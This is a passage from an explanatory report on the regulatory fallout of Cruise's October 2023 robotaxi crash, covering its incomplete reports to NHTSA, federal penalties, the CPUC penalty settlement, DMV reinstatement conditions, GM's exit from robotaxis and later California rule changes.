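Smith's most serious charge was that Cruise misled the public and at some point began to do so intentionally. After the 6:45 a.m. meeting on October 3, Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop "immediately after impacting" the pedestrian, and showing them the 21-second video. The company did not drop that statement until October 13. The evidence for this charge is much stronger than the evidence about the DMV briefing, because senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to update the statement. Their decision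 is weaker evidence that Cruise meant to mislead the DMV. The communications chief defended it by saying that Cruise had given regulators everything and had "no obligation to share anything with the press", which suggests that he, at least, thought the regulators knew about the dragging.

### The reports to NHTSA and the federal penalties

A standing NHTSA order required Cruise to report the crash in writing within one day and update the report on the tenth day, with a narrative of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The one-day report said that the car had hit the pedestrian but left out that it had then moved again, dragging her. The paralegal who drafted the report told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging, but one of the people who approved it was the deputy general counsel who had called the movement the biggest issue that morning.

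The ten-day report repeated that account and said there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for news of the crash and of the pedestrian's condition, and he took an answer about her condition to cover both. No lawyer reviewed the report. Cruise first described the movement in an updated report on November 3, after General Motors pressed for the change and Bleich ordered it. Some employees argued that the narrative had to cover only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash".

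NHTSA and Cruise settled the matter in September 2024. NHTSA's *Consent Order* asserts that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed both reports but left it out. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations and safety for two years, with a possible third. It also corrected four reports on other, less serious crashes. Cruise does not admit in the order that it intended to deceive the agency.

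The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation, which Liedtke (2024) reported in January in *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation into the gruesome Cruise robotaxi*. The case ended that November in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets certain conditions. Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations and run a safety compliance program. For three years, it could be prosecuted if it broke the terms.

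Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted the charge and accepted responsibility. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators. The firm had attributed the omission from the one-day report to a misreading of the rules and a lack of supervision.

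The admission may not mean that Cruise tried to hide the dragging. A company may accept a charge in a settlement to avoid the risk of a trial. An intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than an intent to hide something from it, and the prosecutors' announcement does not identify any employee with either intent. Cruise had sent NHTSA the Full Video about an hour before it filed the false report, which makes it less likely that the report was meant to conceal the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office also accepted Cruise's account that technical difficulties had cut off the video during the NHTSA briefing.

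Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* fairly describes the written report to NHTSA, but Cruise made no such admission about what it told the DMV. Neither federal case examined the DMV briefing. The admission makes it harder to treat all of Cruise's omissions as innocent mistakes, but the DMV's misrepresentation ground for suspension still depends on the October 3 meeting. The best evidence from that meeting is that Cruise's presenter knew the video had connection problems and knew what happened at the end of it, but did not tell the officials.

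## The national pause, the CPUC's case and what became of the permits

The DMV's orders required Cruise to "cease all commercial operations of autonomous vehicles on public roads" in California and to take its driverless test cars off the road there. Police could impound any car Cruise ran under a suspended permit. The DMV had no authority over Cruise's driverless cars in Texas and Arizona, but Cruise chose to stop those two days later.

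### From a California order to a national pause

Cruise announced the wider pause on October 26, 2023. Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, put the fleet at 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix. By those figures, the DMV had grounded two-thirds of the cars and Cruise chose to ground the rest. The San Francisco figure is probably the total fleet there rather than the number of cars on the road at one time, since Cruise had agreed in August to run no more than 150 there at night.

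Cruise said it was pausing to "rebuild public trust". In an email to NHTSA on October 27, it said the pause was not related to any new incidents on the road. Trust was probably not the only reason, since Cruise reached its estimate of the collision software's risk the same day and filed the recall a week later. Quinn Emanuel's review for Cruise quotes another purpose for the pause, "providing the company time to further assess and address the underlying risk".

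Cruise initially planned to keep driving with safety drivers and to continue its preparations in 11 other cities. In mid-November it also halted supervised and manual driving on public roads, although its California permit for testing with a safety driver was still in force.

Vogt resigned as chief executive that month. Cruise (2024) told the CPUC in January that its chief product officer had also left, along with nine employees, including leaders from its legal, government affairs, commercial operations and safety teams. It said the nine had left after an initial analysis of the crash and of Cruise's dealings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among people directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators.

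On December 14 Cruise announced that it was cutting 24 percent of its staff. The suspension had closed its largest market and the company had shelved its near-term plans to expand, though the DMV had not required the cuts. Cruise had also been expensive to run before the suspension. Hull and Welch reported that it had already gone through $1.4 billion in 2023.

### The CPUC's automatic suspension

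When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Cruise automatically lost its CPUC authority to carry passengers. The CPUC's 2020 decision creating its deployment programs required this, and it barred a company from carrying passengers again until the DMV had reinstated its permit. The CPUC did not have to investigate the crash or decide whether Cruise had been honest.

For driverless service, the 2020 decision ties the CPUC's suspension to the DMV "testing permit", although a company needs a deployment permit to enter the program. The matching paragraph for cars with safety drivers refers to the deployment permit, so the difference may be a drafting error. The discrepancy did not affect Cruise, because the DMV suspended both of its driverless permits on the same day.

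CalMatters (2023) reported that the CPUC suspension covered both the deployment program and the driverless pilot program, in which companies carry passengers without charging them. The CPUC's undated list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, also shows Cruise's authority to carry passengers with a safety driver as suspended. Cruise therefore could not use its CPUC deployment authority to carry passengers, even in the cars it was still allowed to test.

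In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the DMV's decision and again asked the CPUC to reverse the expansion it had approved in August. The city had already applied for a rehearing of that approval. According to the CPUC's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024), the application was still pending in June 2024, though the commission had rejected the city's parallel challenge to Waymo's approval.

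### What Cruise told the CPUC

The CPUC also opened a penalty case over what Cruise had told it about the crash. Jose Alvarado, a Cruise government affairs manager, texted CPUC analyst Ashlyn Kong at 12:46 a.m. on October 3 that there had been an incident. He called her at about 12:30 p.m. and followed the company's approved talking points, which left out the pullover maneuver and the dragging. By Kong's account, he said only that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote assistance.

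Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered to show Kong the Full Video and warned her that it was hard to watch, but that she declined. Kong said in a sworn declaration that he neither showed nor offered her any footage.

Two internal messages give Alvarado some support. On October 10 a colleague, Prashanthi Raman, wrote that Cruise had "offered but did not screen share" because the analyst had not asked. On the morning of October 24, Raman asked Alvarado whether Cruise had proactively shared the video with the CPUC. He replied, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer." The October 10 message is the better evidence because Raman wrote it before the DMV suspended the permits, but she had presumably heard about the offer from Alvarado. Her wording also differs from his later account, in which the analyst declined the offer.

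CPUC enforcement staff asked Cruise on October 5 for information about the crash, including video, and gave it 14 days to respond. On October 11 the DMV told the agency's licensing staff that it was trying to get a longer recording. On October 19, the deadline, Cruise sent the Full Video, which showed the car dragging the pedestrian. Its written answer said that the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition "by pulling out of the lane", but did not mention the dragging.

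At 10:49 a.m. on October 24, shortly after the DMV sent its suspension order, Vogt published a blog post about the crash. He wrote that "shortly after the incident" Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". The claim was wrong about the CPUC, which received the video more than two weeks after the crash, in response to a formal request. Less than an hour before the post, Alvarado had told Raman that Cruise had not proactively shared it. There is no evidence that Vogt saw that exchange, but Cruise's staff could have corrected the claim before he published it.

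### The order to show cause

On December 1 a commissioner and an administrative law judge ordered Cruise to explain why the CPUC should not penalize it. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) accused the company of withholding a full account of the crash for 15 days and of misleading the public about its cooperation.

One of the charges had a weak legal basis. The CPUC required driverless operators to send it copies of every report that DMV regulations required. It reasoned that Cruise had broken this rule because the DMV had found Cruise's disclosure inadequate. But DMV regulations did not require a collision report for the October 2 crash. The DMV provision the CPUC cited sets out a ground for suspending a testing permit and does not require a company to report anything.

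The CPUC had a better case under Rule 1.1 of its procedures, which forbids people who do business with the commission from misleading it or its staff "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law". The ruling interpreted this to cover omitting essential facts, even without intent to mislead. If Kong's account of the call is accurate, Alvarado's statement that the car had stopped immediately was misleading because it left out what happened next. The dispute over the video matters less here, because Kong could not have learned from an offer to show footage that it contained something Alvarado had left out.

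The 15 days ran from October 3 to October 18. Cruise could reasonably object to that count, because for most of that time it was working to a deadline that CPUC staff had set. But the deadline applied to its answer to the data request and did not prevent anyone at Cruise from calling Kong to correct what she had heard.

### From $75,000 to $112,500

On January 5, 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and asked to settle the matter through the commission's dispute resolution program. The judge, Robert Mason, refused a week later. In the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), he noted that Cruise was the only party to the penalty case and would be "negotiating against and with itself". He told the company to justify its figure and explain why it should not pay $112,500 instead, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to that amount at a hearing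 on February 6.

The offer also included new reporting duties. Cruise promised to give the CPUC:

- its NHTSA reports on collisions in California, at the same time as it filed them with NHTSA
- a report modeled on the DMV's collision form whenever a car running under a deployment permit was in a crash that caused death, injury or property damage
- a monthly list of cars that staff had to retrieve after they stopped in a travel, bicycle or transit lane or close to a railway crossing, with the location, duration and response time of each stop
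- its answers to the DMV's reinstatement questions, when it sent them to the DMV

The requirement to file collision reports would have closed the gap that let Cruise avoid filing a DMV collision report for October 2. But it applied only to Cruise, and only to cars running under a DMV deployment permit. While that permit was suspended, Cruise had no such cars in California and so had nothing to report. The same was true of the monthly list.

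San Francisco opposed the settlement. In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024), the city argued that the CPUC should not rely on reports Cruise had commissioned, and said the versions it had seen were inaccurate and incomplete. It also objected to Quinn Emanuel's use of the October 3 meeting with city officials as evidence of Cruise's good faith. The city wanted the settlement to acknowledge what had happened. Otherwise, it wanted the CPUC to hold the evidentiary hearing it had first planned.

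The city's most practical objection was that Cruise's offer set no standard for when and how it had to provide complete video recordings. The offer also didn't give the public access to the new data. Cruise's promise of more written reports didn't cover video, which was the most important evidence because much of the dispute with regulators was about which footage Cruise had shown to whom.

The CPUC accepted the modified settlement on June 20, 2024. Kachwala and Shepardson reported that the commission described $112,500 as the maximum penalty. That is correct at $7,500 a day for 15 days, but the order to show cause had also cited a general provision allowing up to $100,000 per offense, with each day counted separately, which could have come to $1.5 million. The general provision applies only where the law sets no other penalty, so Cruise would have had a good argument against it. Because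 the case settled, Alvarado and Kong never had to testify at an evidentiary hearing about their conflicting accounts.

### What the DMV required for reinstatement

The CPUC settlement did not bring Cruise any closer to running driverless cars, because only the DMV could restore the permits it had suspended. With its orders of October 24, the California DMV sent a form for requesting reinstatement and a set of questions. Quinn Emanuel listed eight things that Cruise had to provide:

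- a root cause analysis of the crash
- any changes it had made, with a demonstration of how it had tested and validated them
- changes to its safety procedures and hazard analysis for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians
- related changes to its training
- a detailed explanation of why it had not initially shared complete and unedited data with the DMV
- new procedures for providing such data
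- its full analysis of whether the car's movement after the first stop was an unreasonable risk to safety
- everything it had given NHTSA for the federal investigation

These requirements covered both of the DMV's reasons for the suspension. Besides fixing its software, Cruise had to explain its conduct at the briefing and show that it would handle the next serious crash differently.

By the end of January 2024, Cruise had much of what it needed to answer the DMV. Exponent had identified a root cause, the recall included a software update, and Quinn Emanuel had examined the company's disclosures. The DMV still might not have accepted these answers, because Quinn Emanuel's account of the October 3 briefing conflicted with the DMV's.

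Quinn Emanuel's account of the three months after the suspension mentions no request for a hearing or reinstatement. By then the five-day period for contesting the deployment suspension had long passed. In January, Cruise offered to share its reinstatement answers with the CPUC when it sent them to the DMV, which also suggests that it had not yet submitted a full set. The company seems to have chosen to repair its relationship with the DMV rather than fight the orders.

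### The end of the robotaxi business

Cruise returned to public roads slowly, starting outside California. It resumed with a small fleet of human-driven cars in Phoenix in April 2024, according to Kachwala and Shepardson, who reported in June that its authority to carry passengers in California was still suspended. In May it began supervised autonomous driving in Phoenix, with a safety driver behind the wheel, and then expanded this to Dallas and Houston. In September Cruise announced that it would return to the Bay Area cities of Sunnyvale and Mountain View, first with human-driven cars and then with a few supervised autonomous ones, neither of which required the suspended permits.

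The DMV had restored neither driverless permit by December 10, 2024, when General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. GM cited an increasingly competitive market and the considerable time and resources needed to expand the service. It planned to combine Cruise's technical teams with its own and focus on driver assistance for privately owned cars.

General Motors did not give the suspension as its reason. Cruise's losses before the crash make General Motors' explanation credible, since Cruise spent $1.4 billion in less than ten months even with its permits intact. But the suspension probably weakened the commercial case, because Cruise went more than a year without driverless service in its main market while Waymo kept operating there. It is unclear how much this affected General Motors' decision, and competition and cost might have led to the same result later.

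### Later changes to California's rules

California changed several autonomous vehicle rules after 2023, but there is little evidence that the Cruise case caused any particular change. On November 7, 2024, the CPUC adopted its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which covers its deployment and pilot programs in general, unlike the duties in the Cruise settlement. Long before the crash, the commission had planned to revisit its rules. According to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September 2026 proposal, the commission's earlier deployment decision already provided for a later review of the companies' data.

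In 2024 the Legislature also passed Assembly Bill 1777, which addressed how hard it was to ticket a car with no driver. From July 2026 police could issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car appeared to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer had to pass the notice on to the DMV. The notice is not a fine, but it gives the DMV a record of violations to use in deciding whether to act against a company. Such notices would have done little about the DMV's complaint that Cruise had withheld information, because they concern how a car drives rather than what a company tells regulators after a crash.

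The CPUC's September 2026 proposal addressed how a suspended company could regain its CPUC authority, a question Cruise would have faced if the DMV had restored its permits. The commission's pilot rules required it to decide for itself whether a company could safely resume service, while the deployment rules only barred it from reinstating a company before the DMV did. Under the proposal, a company would have to show CPUC staff that it had resolved the problem behind its suspension. Staff could then restore its authority or refer a difficult case to the commissioners.

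San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted a stricter rule, under which staff could restore only pilot authority for cars with safety drivers, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the commission. Cruise's suspension would have failed that test on safety grounds alone. But the CPUC said a clearer process was needed because its earlier decisions were inconsistent with each other, and it did not mention Cruise in that part of the proposal. The proposal had no legal effect unless the commission adopted it, which it could do on October 8, 2026, at the earliest.

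The DMV had meanwhile proposed penalties short of suspension in its own rewritten rules, such as limits on where a company could operate and how many cars it could run. In August 2023 it had asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, and Cruise complied. In November 2026 it imposed a restriction narrower than a suspension on Waymo, banning its cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).
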